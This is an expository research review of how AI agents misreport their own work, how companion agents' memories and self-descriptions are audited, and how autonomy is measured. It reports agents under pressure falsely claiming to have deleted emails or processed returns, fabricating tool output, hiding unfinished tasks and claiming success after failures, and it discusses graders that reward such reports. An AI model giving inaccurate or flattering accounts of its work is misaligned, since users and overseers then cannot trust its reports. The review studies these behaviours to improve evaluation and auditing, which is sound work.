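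The highest rates probably overstate how often a user would be misled. Sethi and colleagues counted it as fabrication if the tool returned "#Zx!!" and the model told the user that the balance was "#Zx!!", but most users would see that something was wrong. Models could repeat an unusable value this way mainly when it was garbled or redacted, the two kinds of failure with the highest rates.

The broken tools in the study by Guo and colleagues returned clear error messages, but these were not enough. The tasks may explain the difference. An account balance in a fictional system has only one source, so a model that gets no result has nothing to base an answer on. The agents in the study by Guo and colleagues could guess from general knowledge, search the web or open another file. An error message may therefore help most when the agent has no other way to produce a plausible answer.

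In OverclaimBench, agents usually had no error message to report. An agent that stops after reading half of the files gets no warning that the rest are unread, so it has to compare its own calls with the list of files or notice that it never finished.

### Pressure during everyday tasks

*AgentDecept* (2026) tests longer tasks in simulated applications for email, shopping, payments and music. Each of its 477 task variants adds one of six kinds of pressure. For example, a message from someone in authority may contradict the user's request, a notice may threaten the agent's future eligibility for work, or a service may limit the number of queries. The agent can always respond honestly, even if only by telling the user what it could not do.

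A model judge checked each agent's reports against what the agent had seen and done by that point. Among the runs it could classify, the deception rates were:

| Model | Judged deceptive |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.7% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.5% |
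| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.8% |

The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, does not seem to have favored its own family, since the two Gemini models received the highest rates.

Most of the cases were explicit false claims. In an email task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. GLM 5.3 FlashX failed to return an Amazon order because of login errors, but reported success and wrote what looked like tool results, including return numbers, in its own message. Anyone reading only the agent's text could have mistaken these results for log entries.

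Other reports omitted unfinished work. A user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add some songs to a playlist and remove others. It added the songs but abandoned the removals after receiving a notice that threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the whole task as complete and told the user only about the additions.

These rates do not show how much the pressure contributed, because the main results cover only the pressured version of each variant and not its counterpart without pressure. In a follow-up, the researchers took 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had been deceptive after receiving a notice from an authority at the start, and delayed the notice until the fifteenth turn. Many runs ended before the notice was due. Six runs were still deceptive, and in four of those the notice had never arrived, so agents can evidently make false reports in these tasks without the intended pressure.

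The results also differ sharply from those of OverclaimBench. Opus 5 had no deceptive runs under pressure, but it overclaimed in 36% of its file reviews. GPT-5.6 Sol was deceptive in 15% of its pressure runs and failed in 56% of its file reviews, counting undisclosed gaps. The two tests define failure differently, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, a developer who had seen only the pressure test would have had little warning of how Opus 5 reports on a long review. One likely reason for the difference is that failed calls and threatening notices appear in the agent's input as distinct events, whereas an unopened file does not appear there.

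### Claims of success after failed tasks

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) looked for false reports in runs from existing tests, without adding obstacles or pressure. The largest set contained 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents running on eight model families. A program had already checked whether each conversation left the company's database in the correct final state.

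The agents failed 1,730 of the tasks, and in 616 of these failures (35.6%), or about 6% of all conversations, they claimed success in the closing message. The share of failures in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking wrote out its reasoning before answering, but Advani found that it tended to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

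False claims of success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks. Only in telecom could the simulated customer check the result independently, which may have discouraged false claims or exposed them before the conversation ended. Advani cautions that because only one set of tasks had such a check, something else about telecom may explain the difference.

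An agent that fails a task and claims success has not always overclaimed. If it cancels the wrong booking and then says that the cancellation went through, it has made a mistake, but its message agrees with the log. Advani identified false success by combining the failed outcome with phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed", so the 616 cases may include accurate reports of mistaken actions as well as overclaims.

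In a second set of tests, coding agents recorded their own status as "success" or "fail" in a database, so no one had to interpret their wording. The agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. This set covers only agent designs that sometimes recorded a failure, and the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

Figures from real work are harder to interpret. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. According to Smyth and colleagues, inaccurate reports by the agent about its own work made up 22.58% of these episodes. This is not a share of all sessions or reports, and it leaves out false reports that developers believed, since they had no reason to object to them.

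Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate reports made up a growing share of these episodes over time, while the overall rate of episodes fell. False reports may have become more common, or they may have declined more slowly than other problems. Developers may also have become better at noticing them.

### Graders that reward apparent success

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training causes these false reports. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A grader that sees only the final message may score a convincing false report as highly as real work. It may also score an honest admission of failure lower, in which case training would discourage honesty.

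In an example from *AgentDecept*, a user asked for help returning a cabinet and wanted the email with the return label forwarded to a friend, but the attached label was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another created a text file, gave it the label's original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion. The score was used only for evaluation, but a similar score in training would have rewarded the false report.

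According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also cite studies that found that people tend to judge assertive answers as more factual, and that training on human feedback can make a model more convincing without making it right more often.

Giving the grader the full transcript would help only if the grader used it. Training often assigns one score to a whole run, so a high score can reinforce everything in the run, including a false statement made halfway through.

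OpenAI has since trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, with uneven results. GPT-5 always reported the problem when Guo and colleagues asked it to download a file that did not exist, but it did not report broken file-reading tools in 62.5% of cases. The later GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. The training may have taught models to report the kinds of failure it included, but taught them much less about reporting failure in general.

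### A habit learned on short tasks

False reports could also develop even if no grader was ever fooled. If the training tasks were short enough for a model to finish nearly all of them, a habit of doing the work and then reporting it would earn the same reward as a habit of reporting the work as done whatever happened. The difference would appear only when the model met a task long or tedious enough to leave unfinished. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

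This explanation fits OverclaimBench, where agents could finish the reviews but often stopped early. It also fits a finding by the evaluation organization METR, which Smyth and colleagues cite, that cheating was concentrated on METR's hardest tasks. The coding agents that Advani studied showed the opposite pattern. Among failed runs, the share in which the agent recorded a success fell from 88.2% on the easiest tasks to 70.1% on the hardest. Perhaps a hard task gives an agent more signs that something has gone wrong.

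A finished model would behave much the same under either explanation. To tell them apart, a developer would have to search the training records for false reports that received high scores. Outside researchers do not normally have these records.

### Ordinary mistakes

Some false reports may be mistakes rather than the result of a learned tendency to exaggerate. An agent working through 519 files could lose track of which ones it has opened. It could also print many files with one command, receive only part of the output, and then treat every file as read.

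A model may also describe what it expected to find. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file with a faulty step from the proof review and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. The researchers suggest that the model recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text.

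Reports about actions could go wrong in the same way. A finished review normally covers all the files, so a model writing up its review may say that it covered them all even when it didn't. The laptop that o3 described would be real for many human programmers who said they had run some code. It is hard to see why a grader would reward that detail specifically.

In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Simple miscounting does not explain this well. If agents were just losing track of a few files, most overclaims should come from reviews that were almost complete.

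Agents also often have enough information to report a failure honestly. When Guo and colleagues told three models not to guess and to report any problems promptly, unreported failures fell from 64–83% of cases to 25–50%. The instruction added no information about what the agents' tools had returned, so in many of the original cases the agents must already have had enough to report accurately.

If false reports were only mistakes, some agents should also understate their work, for example by saying they had skipped files they had read. OverclaimBench can't show how often this happens, because the judge never classifies the reports of agents that touched every file. Checking those 366 reports for claimed gaps that did not exist would show whether agents also understate their work.

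## Diaries and self-descriptions compared with system records

A companion chatbot may tell its user "I remember you" or "talking with you has changed me". Tool calls rarely show whether such claims are true, so an auditor needs records from the mechanism that should make them true, such as a saved file of facts about the user.

Ikeda and Ishikawa used these records to check claims by Lita, a companion agent they built and ran on their company's Slack workspace. Nine colleagues chatted with Lita in Japanese for about a month, and Lita could also start conversations.

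### The audit of Lita

The audit uses the agent's self-description, its users' judgments of that description, the memory system's write logs and the source code. For each claim, the auditor works out which mechanism should make it true and which records would show that the mechanism ran. The auditor then compares those records with the users' ratings and gives a verdict of supported, contradicted or unresolved. An unresolved verdict must include a reason, to distinguish claims that nobody audited from claims that the records can't settle.

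The participants rated text that Claude Opus 4.6 and one of the researchers wrote from Lita's stored notes about itself, not Lita's own words. Claude drafted a short self-portrait and seven statements, and the researcher revised the draft. One statement, that Lita "feels itself changing and growing through conversations with everyone", condensed 33 notes, each about a small change, into one much larger claim.

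Lita had three layers of lasting memory:

| Layer | Contents | Entries written | Entries kept | Did accumulation work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | Facts about each user | 253 | 253 | Yes |
| User model | Observations about each user's habits | 402 | 106 | No |
| Self-narrative | Lita's notes about itself | 184 | 50 | No |

In the user model and the self-narrative, every entry started with a confidence of 0.3. If a new entry matched an old one, the software should have raised the old entry's confidence by 0.1 instead of storing a duplicate. The software gave the language model the entries with the highest confidence and, when a store filled up, removed the entry with the lowest. Over time, this should have established repeated observations and removed one-off ones.

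The test for a match split each entry on spaces and required at least three words in common. Japanese does not put spaces between words, so each entry counted as a single word and no two entries could match. Ikeda and Ishikawa compared all 1,225 pairs of notes in the final self-narrative and found no shared words. Every entry in both layers stayed at 0.3 for the whole month. The design also included a weekly consolidation of the notes and a routine for pruning weak entries, but the deployed code did not call either one.

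Because all the entries had equal confidence, the software removed the oldest one when a store was full. On every turn, it gave the model the eight oldest surviving notes about itself rather than the eight best established.

The user model discarded 73.6% of its observations, mostly because its store was small. It could hold three observations on each of four topics, or 12 per user and 120 across the ten accounts (nine participants and a pilot account). Even with a working test, at least 70% of the 402 observations could not have been kept as separate entries. The limit also largely explains why the most talkative participant lost the largest share. The store kept 12 of the 61 observations about that person, compared with 10 of 15 about the least talkative one. Because the test was faulty, Lita could not merge repeated observations into the ones it kept, or use how often they recurred to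 decide which to keep.

### Users' ratings and the location of the evidence

The table compares four claims with the records. The percentages in the second column are average positions on the rating scale, not shares of participants, so 66.7% means an average rating of 5 on a seven-point scale.

| Claim | Users' rating | Records | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lita is sensitive to sound | 72.2% | Sound-related words appeared in 18.2% of the messages Lita initiated and 3.5% of users' messages | Supported |
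| Lita remembered past talks | 66.7% | All 253 facts survived, and Lita retrieved 39 of them more than once | Supported |
| Lita understood my interests | 50.0% | The user model never accumulated anything | Designed mechanism contradicted, other routes unresolved |
| Lita changed through its conversations | One of nine agreed | The self-narrative never accumulated anything | Designed mechanism contradicted, other routes unresolved |

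The claim that Lita changed could be true. Its notes still went into every prompt, and once the store held 50 of them, each new note replaced the oldest, so Lita's conversations kept changing the text that shaped its replies. Nobody tested whether the replies changed too. The participants could not judge this well either, because the statement was about conversations "with everyone" and each of them had seen only their own. Five of the nine neither agreed nor disagreed with the statement.

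Ikeda and Ishikawa argue that users can check a self-description only when the evidence is in the agent's behavior or in themselves. A transcript shows whether Lita keeps mentioning sounds, and users know whether they feel understood. The evidence about memory is mostly in the software. Users notice when the agent recalls something from last week and may notice when it forgets, but they cannot see it discard hundreds of observations. Participants could ask Lita to list what it had stored about them, but the list did not show what the software had discarded or whether its confidence in any entry had ever increased.

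The researchers suggest that people who see one kind of memory work also credit the agent with kinds that don't work. This is plausible, but the study can't test it because the questionnaire was anonymous, so ratings can't be matched to logs. Most participants also had little contact with Lita, in sessions of under five minutes, so they may have been reluctant to endorse any intimate statement, whatever the software did. "Understood my interests" scored 50.0% and "understood me" only 24.1%, although both depend largely on the same store.

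### Replaying the month with a different test

Ikeda and Ishikawa estimated how much Lita would have accumulated with a working test by replaying the 184 self-narrative entries in order and having GPT-4o decide which ones matched. The entries included notes about a washing machine, frozen dumplings and the thickness of soba broth. Under a strict criterion, two entries matched only if they recorded the same specific realization, and the replay merged one entry. Under a looser criterion, an entry matched if it added nothing new about Lita's character. This merged 47 entries (25.5%), but only two would have reached 0.7, the confidence at which the software treated an entry as settled.

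Two members of the research team then judged 100 pairs of notes using the same wording. On the looser criterion they agreed on 58 pairs, when about 57 would be expected by chance, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.02. One coder marked 36 pairs as redundant and the other 24, but only nine pairs were marked by both. The human judgments were therefore too inconsistent to assess this judge against, unlike those in the study of coding sessions, which provided a stable standard that the weak judge failed to meet.

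The estimate of 25.5% therefore means little on its own. When the researchers corrected for the judge's errors, it rose to 37.5% using the pairs on which the coders agreed, and to 52.2% or 63.0% using only one coder's answers, depending on the coder. The judge also found 5.8% of 398 pairs redundant when the prompt was in Japanese, but 0.3% of the same pairs when it was in English. The replay kept Lita's notes fixed, whereas a working store would have changed Lita's prompts and therefore its later notes.

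None of this weakens the finding that two layers failed. To establish it, the researchers only had to check whether any entry's confidence had changed, which required no judgment about meaning.

### Diaries in the code of twelve systems

Lita's software at least returned some of its notes to the model. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) found that not all software does this. They read the code and prompts of twelve open-source projects, including companions, assistants and add-on memory components, but did not run the software, so their findings concern what each system is set up to do. They point out that writing a record, returning it to the model and showing it to the user are separate steps.

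In a companion called pulse, a timer periodically wakes the model and offers it a choice of exploring, creating something, contacting the user or resting. If the model chooses to rest, the software still saves an episode with a short note and gives it to the model at later wake-ups. The model might then tell the user that it had a quiet afternoon. The episode is good evidence that the timer fired and that the model chose to rest, but any other detail in the note about the afternoon is the model's own composition.

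The same software keeps journal entries about the agent, the user and their relationship. If an entry has not changed for 30 days, the software prompts the model to revise it, and after 90 days the prompt emphasizes growth more. A pulse agent that says it has grown may therefore be responding to these timed prompts.

The add-on dylan-heartbeat also wakes a model, which can write a diary entry instead of messaging the user. The software saves these entries in dated files. Feng and colleagues found no code that returns them to the model, but the software does reload the conversation history. If a user reads about a subject in the diary and the agent brings it up the next day, the agent more likely got it from the conversation history than from the diary.

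Sometimes a self-description comes from the developer. For example, the prompt for GAIA, one of the assistants, describes it as remembering everything, but its software stores and retrieves only selected information.

### Three checks for a diary

These cases suggest three questions to ask about any diary:

1. Did the model write the entry from recorded events?
2. Does the model receive the entry again later?
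3. Does removing or altering the entry change what the agent does?

The first check is to compare an agent's report with a log, and it works best when something other than the agent recorded the events. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed thirteen copies of Eko, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island for 30 hours each with no assigned task. Each copy kept one file for past events and another for techniques and beliefs, while the simulator recorded its position. Eight copies wrote that they had climbed the Spire, the island's highest point, and the position records confirm all eight climbs.

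The agents' explanations were less reliable. One agent concluded that a ring flew farther than other objects because its shape gave it an aerodynamic advantage, but the simulator doesn't model aerodynamics. Another recorded a "50-cycle juggling marathon", then worked out that the cycles had been too short for real catches, canceled the record and tried again. An auditor should therefore check an agent's account of what happened separately from its explanation of why it happened.

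The wording of an entry may also reflect the prompt more than events. Of Lita's notes about itself, 99.5% opened with one of two stock phrases, both of which appeared as examples in the prompt. Ikeda and Ishikawa first attributed this uniformity to the model's own style, but withdrew that interpretation after inspecting the prompt.

### Why an unread diary cannot carry a goal

*Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) describes a long simulation with several agents in which the archives contained every expected weekly summary. The paper notes that this shows the software kept producing summaries, not that any agent recalled or used them.

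In the systems described here, a model's weights stay the same between sessions. Apart from chance in sampling, what the model does next depends only on those weights and its input:

P(action | weights, input)

Suppose an agent writes "Tomorrow I will finish the tower" in a diary that never returns to its input, either automatically or because the agent opens the file. The entry cannot carry the goal into the next session, because deleting it or replacing "tower" with "bridge" would not change the probability of any action in that session.

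The agent may still work on the tower the next day, because the same prompt could lead it to choose the same goal again. It might then write a second diary entry that matches the first. A reader would see what looks like a lasting ambition, although nothing carried over between sessions.

A goal can also persist through a conversation history, a task list, a scheduled reminder or the half-built tower. A person could read the diary and repeat the goal to the agent, or a developer could train the model on the diary. An auditor who finds no code for loading the diary has to rule out these routes before concluding that the goal did not persist. If the agent can open its own files, the auditor should also search the log for calls that opened the diary.

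*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes an agent that organizes research records and depends on its own notes because it remembers nothing of earlier conversations. At the end of each session, it writes a few lines about why it filed things as it did, so that it can follow the same reasoning next time. An agent that relies on such notes cannot later use what it leaves out. In a test from *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), a user mentioned their political views while asking for help with a journaling exercise. The agent saved only notes about the exercise, so the user's politics could not influence its later answers.

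Passing the second check can be a matter of degree. Eko's session restarts every hour, and the software then gives the model its whole file of techniques but only a one-line summary of each past event, so the agent has to open the event file to learn more. One agent drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. Each time, it reviewed its list of finished figures and chose a new one, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. The island also returned to its original state every hour, so no half-finished drawing could have reminded the agent of the project. By far the most likely explanation is that it used its memory files to continue.

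### Experiments that remove or alter entries

Cloos and colleagues ran the third check on three of their agents. They deleted every mention of one technique or belief from an agent's files, then compared the edited agent with an intact copy over five one-hour runs on each of four tasks.

One task was to build as many five-block towers as possible. The island starts with only 12 blocks, enough for two towers, but throwing a rock hard enough creates more. When the researchers erased this technique from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, and its scores on the other tasks did not change significantly. They erased another agent's false belief that it should stack blocks by throwing rather than placing them, and its tallest tower got taller. When they erased the technique of jumping before a throw from a third agent's files, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land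 a block on the Spire. But it got more objects onto the Spire in a separate task, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand.

This is strong evidence that written notes can change what an agent does, because the model was the same and only the notes differed. But the researchers chose the agents and the entries, so the results do not show how often an ordinary entry matters. They also erased each item from both files at once, so it is unclear whether the diary of events had any effect beyond that of the list of techniques.

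Larger experiments suggest that many summaries have little influence. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four memory systems with 13 models in nine environments. The stored material included full records of earlier attempts and short lessons drawn from them. Removing the full records or replacing them with unrelated ones usually lowered the agents' success rates. Corrupting the lessons, or replacing them with irrelevant statements or strings of symbols, often made almost no difference.

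One of these systems stored only lessons. Removing them lowered success on web tasks, but replacing them with meaningless symbols mostly did not. Having a block of text in that position seems to have helped, whatever it contained. An experimenter who only deletes a diary could therefore wrongly conclude that its content mattered. A better test would also substitute another entry of the same length and format.

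The lessons were often vague. One advised the agent to refine its search query if a search kept returning unrelated information, which a capable model would probably do anyway. Eko's notes could be far more specific. One agent's route up the Spire had ten numbered steps with coordinates. That difference may explain much of the contrast between the two studies. Zhao and colleagues also mainly measured whether agents succeeded, so they could have missed changes in how the agents worked. A success rate alone would not show, for example, that an agent in *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) whose stored records were hidden extracted a PDF a second time and reopened a catalogue to work out prices it had already established.

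Altering a diary entry can have a large effect when the entry tells the agent what to do next. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave five models notes that were plausible but wrong for the task, such as advice to use an unsuitable part of a website. According to a model judge, the agents followed the note at their first step in 63–72% of cases. On the tasks where Qwen3.5-27B complied, its success rate was 49.0% without the note and 23.5% with it. The researchers selected the 77 tasks partly because notes changed the outcome for one of two Qwen models, so the damage would probably be smaller on typical tasks. They also wrote the notes themselves, whereas an agent writes its own diary.

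*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) reports a small experiment that comes closest to testing the claim "talking with you has changed me." An agent began with a file that described it as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam changed the file to describe a decisive agent and let the agent build up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. On five difficult tasks, a model judge's rating of the agent's decisiveness rose from 2.0 to 7.0. Restoring the original file while keeping the memories lowered the rating only to 5.4, so about two-thirds of the change remained.

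Anyone who had read only the restored self-description would have expected the original behavior. Memories from the agent's conversations had changed how it acted, but they recorded what users wanted, so the agent may have been following those preferences rather than keeping a new character. Swapping in memories from users with different preferences, or telling the agent that a new user prefers caution, would help show which explanation is right.

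The third check has mostly covered techniques, lessons and preferences. A goal that an agent wrote for itself is a harder case, and the Eko agent that drew a new figure every hour would be a good subject. Erasing its list of finished figures should make it start repeating them. If it still drew a figure each hour after someone erased every mention of drawing from its diary, the habit would be coming from the model and its standing instructions.

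## Measuring autonomy without relying on the agent's account

Erasing an agent's notes can show whether one of its goals depended on them. Judging how independently the agent acts overall takes more kinds of records, because measurable autonomy has at least five parts:

| Question | Records that help to answer it |
|---|---|
| What started the activity? | Timer settings and incoming messages, with their times |
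| Who set the goal? | The system prompt, standing files and users' messages |
| Who chose the steps? | Checklists and instructions in the model's input, compared with its tool calls |
| How long did the agent run without human input? | The times of messages, approvals and interruptions |
| Does the goal recur when nothing restates it? | New sessions with an empty memory and a prompt that does not mention the goal |

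The parts of autonomy can vary separately, so a single autonomy score would hide differences between systems. A backup script may run every night for years without human input, but a person chose its goal and every step. A coding agent asked to "make this website faster" may choose nearly every step, although a person started it, set its goal and will check the result ten minutes later.

The last question is the hardest. If a goal keeps returning with no trace of it in the prompt, the memory or the agent's surroundings, it must come from the model's weights. But then every other agent running on that model may tend toward the same goal, so its return would not show that this agent had a lasting project of its own.

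### Posting times on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-style site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Within days, accounts on the site were debating their own consciousness and had founded a religion called Crustafarianism. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's 1.5 million claimed agents, and that an exposed database let people post as any of them. These findings gave good reason to doubt that the accounts' behavior was a sign of AI independence, as many people had taken it to be.

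Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used posting times to estimate which accounts people were prompting. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, whose heartbeat timer wakes them on a schedule. According to Li, Moltbook's instructions set the interval between visits at four hours or more. An agent on a timer should therefore post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person might prompt an agent at any moment. Li measured evenness with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

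CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / average interval

A CoV of 0 means that every interval is the same length. The method needs at least five posts, which left 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts in a 14-day dataset:

| CoV | Li's classification | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes. The first accounts to post about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all had a CoV above 1.0, and none of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous account. Li concluded that the viral stories were overwhelmingly the work of people.

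Even a perfect classification would identify only what started each post. A person can write a message and have a timer publish it, or tell an agent to post something immediately and leave the subject to the model.

### The effect of one long gap

During those 14 days, a security breach took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, according to Li. A single gap of that length can change an agent's classification. Suppose an agent posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours. The average is 4 hours, the standard deviation is 0.63 hours and the CoV is 0.16, which is very regular. Adding one 44-hour interval raises the average to 10.7 hours, the standard deviation to 14.9 hours and the CoV to 1.40, so the agent counts as human-influenced.

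A longer record would not fix this. For an agent that posts exactly every four hours apart from one 44-hour gap, with n normal intervals:

CoV = 10√n / (n + 11)

The result is above 1.0 for every n from 2 to 76. A 14-day period fits at most 73 four-hour intervals besides the gap, which would give 1.02. So if the calculation included the outage, it would have classed every perfectly regular four-hourly agent that posted both before and after it as human-influenced.

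Li's methods section lists only one exclusion, for intervals shorter than a second, and none for the outage. It is unclear how many accounts have a gap from the outage, though accounts that joined after the restart do not. The paper says the outage began on January 31 in some passages and on February 1 in others, and the exact times in the methods section are 68 hours apart, not 44.

Both versions put all of February 2 inside the outage. But Li counts 101 comments by four accounts on that day, and *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) quotes a post from the same date. The site may have been partly open, in which case fewer agents would have the full gap in their records. Li has published the code and derived data, so someone could check by recalculating the shares without the intervals that span the outage.

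### The shutdown as a test of the method

Li used the same outage as the main validation of the method. When Moltbook came back, it had reset every agent's login token, so operators had to re-authenticate them by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this to mean that human-operated agents had returned first, as expected if the classification was right.

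The reset applied to all agents, though, so even one that ran entirely on a timer could not post until its owner logged it in again. The order of return therefore shows whose owners acted first, regardless of how the agents normally worked. The comparison may also be circular, because if an account posted before the outage and returned soon after it, the outage is included as a long gap between its posts, which would make its timing irregular by definition. The overall figure of 36.9% conflicts with the 54.8% that Li reports elsewhere for the same category.

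Li also describes the opposite order of return. The autonomous share of active accounts rose from 9.2% just before the shutdown to 47.9% just after it. Li attributes this to timer-driven agents, which needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before people did. Li treats both findings as support for the method, so it is unclear what result would have counted against it.

The viral themes became less common after the restart, which Li took as further evidence that they had depended on people. Posts about consciousness fell from 10.2% to 4.0% of the total. But the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to Moltbook's own instructions, fell further, from 17.2% to 4.4%. A theme's decline after the restart therefore does not show that people had been promoting it.

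The other signals Li tested also failed to support the timing categories. Signs of promotion, task completion or forced talk about being an AI were not significantly related to regularity (P = 0.20), and neither were the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts (P = 0.42). Li suggests that content and timing capture different kinds of human influence. This may be right, but the timing categories would still have little support beyond the evidence from the shutdown.

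Li acknowledges that the study had no labelled data, meaning posts known to come from prompted or unprompted agents. Researchers could create some by running one group of agents on timers and having people prompt a second group at will, then calculate the CoV for each group. They should also include agents run both ways, since an owner can leave a timer running and still step in occasionally.

### Irregular posting without a person

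A timer may set when an agent checks the site without making it post each time. Suppose an agent checks every four hours and has the same independent probability p of posting at each visit. The coefficient of variation (CoV) of the intervals between its posts will be √(1 − p), or 0.71 if it posts at half of its visits. The agent counts as autonomous only if its CoV is below 0.5, which requires posting at more than three-quarters of its visits. An agent that posts only when it finds something worth discussing would usually post less often than that, so it would not count as autonomous even though no one had prompted it.

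Lewis lists other causes of irregular timing: mentions that trigger an immediate reply, rate limits, automatic retries, an owner's laptop shutting down, and an account running out of credit. Lewis concludes that very regular timing can prove automation, but irregular timing is only weak evidence of a person.

Software that works in rapid bursts separated by long pauses has a high CoV, so it can be classed as irregular. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting or commenting after 40 days and classed 99 as irregular, using a CoV threshold of 0.7. These accounts acted so fast that they were almost certainly automated. The most active one had taken 58,995 actions, with a median of 0.012 seconds between them. Li tried to avoid this problem by analyzing only posts, but software can publish posts in bursts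 too.

Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, looked for a four-hour rhythm in activity across the whole site during its first week. The strength of such a rhythm runs from 0, if activity is spread evenly over the four-hour cycle, to 1, if it all falls at the same point. The result was 0.0308, at most a weak sign of a shared rhythm. Individual agents could still have followed a four-hour rhythm, because if thousands of them each woke every four hours but started at different times, their combined activity would look almost even.

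The interval may not have been four hours for every agent either. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe instructions for agents to check Moltbook every 30 minutes. They found that the site's instruction files changed six times in 40 days, so both intervals may be correct, but for different dates.

### Who supplied the subject and the steps

Li traced the consciousness theme to a January 28 post about error correction in several fields, apparently by an agent called Dominus, and suggested that a person had carefully composed it. Lewis found that on the same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Software must have submitted that comment, and a model probably wrote it, although a person could still have chosen the subject.

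The scaffold could also have led an agent to post about its own nature without a human prompting it. Lewis points out that OpenClaw's default SOUL.md file, at least in the version available later in 2026, contains the line "You're becoming someone." Moltbook's instructions included a suggestion to start a discussion about life as an AI or agent. Posting times can't show whether such a post came from these files, a human prompt or a tendency in the model, but the agent's full input could.

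Zerhoudi and colleagues got better evidence on who chose the steps by comparing archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files with changes in activity on the site. New rate limits and content filters had immediate effects. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until the site made it an explicit step in the checklist that agents fetched and followed. When Moltbook redesigned the checklist in March, the number of daily posts halved. Other things may have changed at the same time, but the pattern suggests that Moltbook's developers chose many of the steps, even for agents whose owners were not involved.

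People were probably behind much of the Moltbook spectacle. The stronger evidence for this comes from the exposed database and from Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Li, Stewart traced several of the most viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist. The figures of 15.3% and 54.8% are not reliable estimates of how many agents acted independently.

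### How long Claude Code runs between human inputs

A company that operates an agent can record directly when people step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses such records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The main measure is turn length, which is how long Claude works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. Only one turn in a thousand lasted that long, so the increase reflects the most ambitious uses of the product, not ordinary ones. The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic suggests that growing trust and harder tasks contributed, because better models alone should have caused sudden jumps.

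Anthropic acknowledges that turn length is a rough measure of autonomy. A version of Claude that generates text 2.5 times as fast could finish a 45-minute turn in as little as 18 minutes while making the same decisions. Subagents working in parallel also shorten turns. Slow tests lengthen them, although the agent decides nothing while it waits. Some long turns may have included human approvals, since Anthropic does not list an approval among the events that end a turn.

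Approvals and interruptions give a fuller picture:

| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude acted without manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Together, the approval and interruption figures suggest that as people gain experience, they stop checking each action in advance and step in when something goes wrong. The approval figures alone would suggest that they simply supervise the agent less. However, people who stay for hundreds of sessions may have worked differently from the start. Their turns may also be longer, giving them more time to interrupt each one.

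Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of the cases where Claude stopped itself, it was offering the user a choice between approaches. These stops help show who chose the steps, as well as how long the agent ran. A 40-minute turn after the user has chosen the approach involves less independence than one in which the agent chose it.

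Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests into sessions for agents that other companies build on its models, so it had Claude judge 998,481 individual tool calls. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% of calls for complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, since manual checks showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

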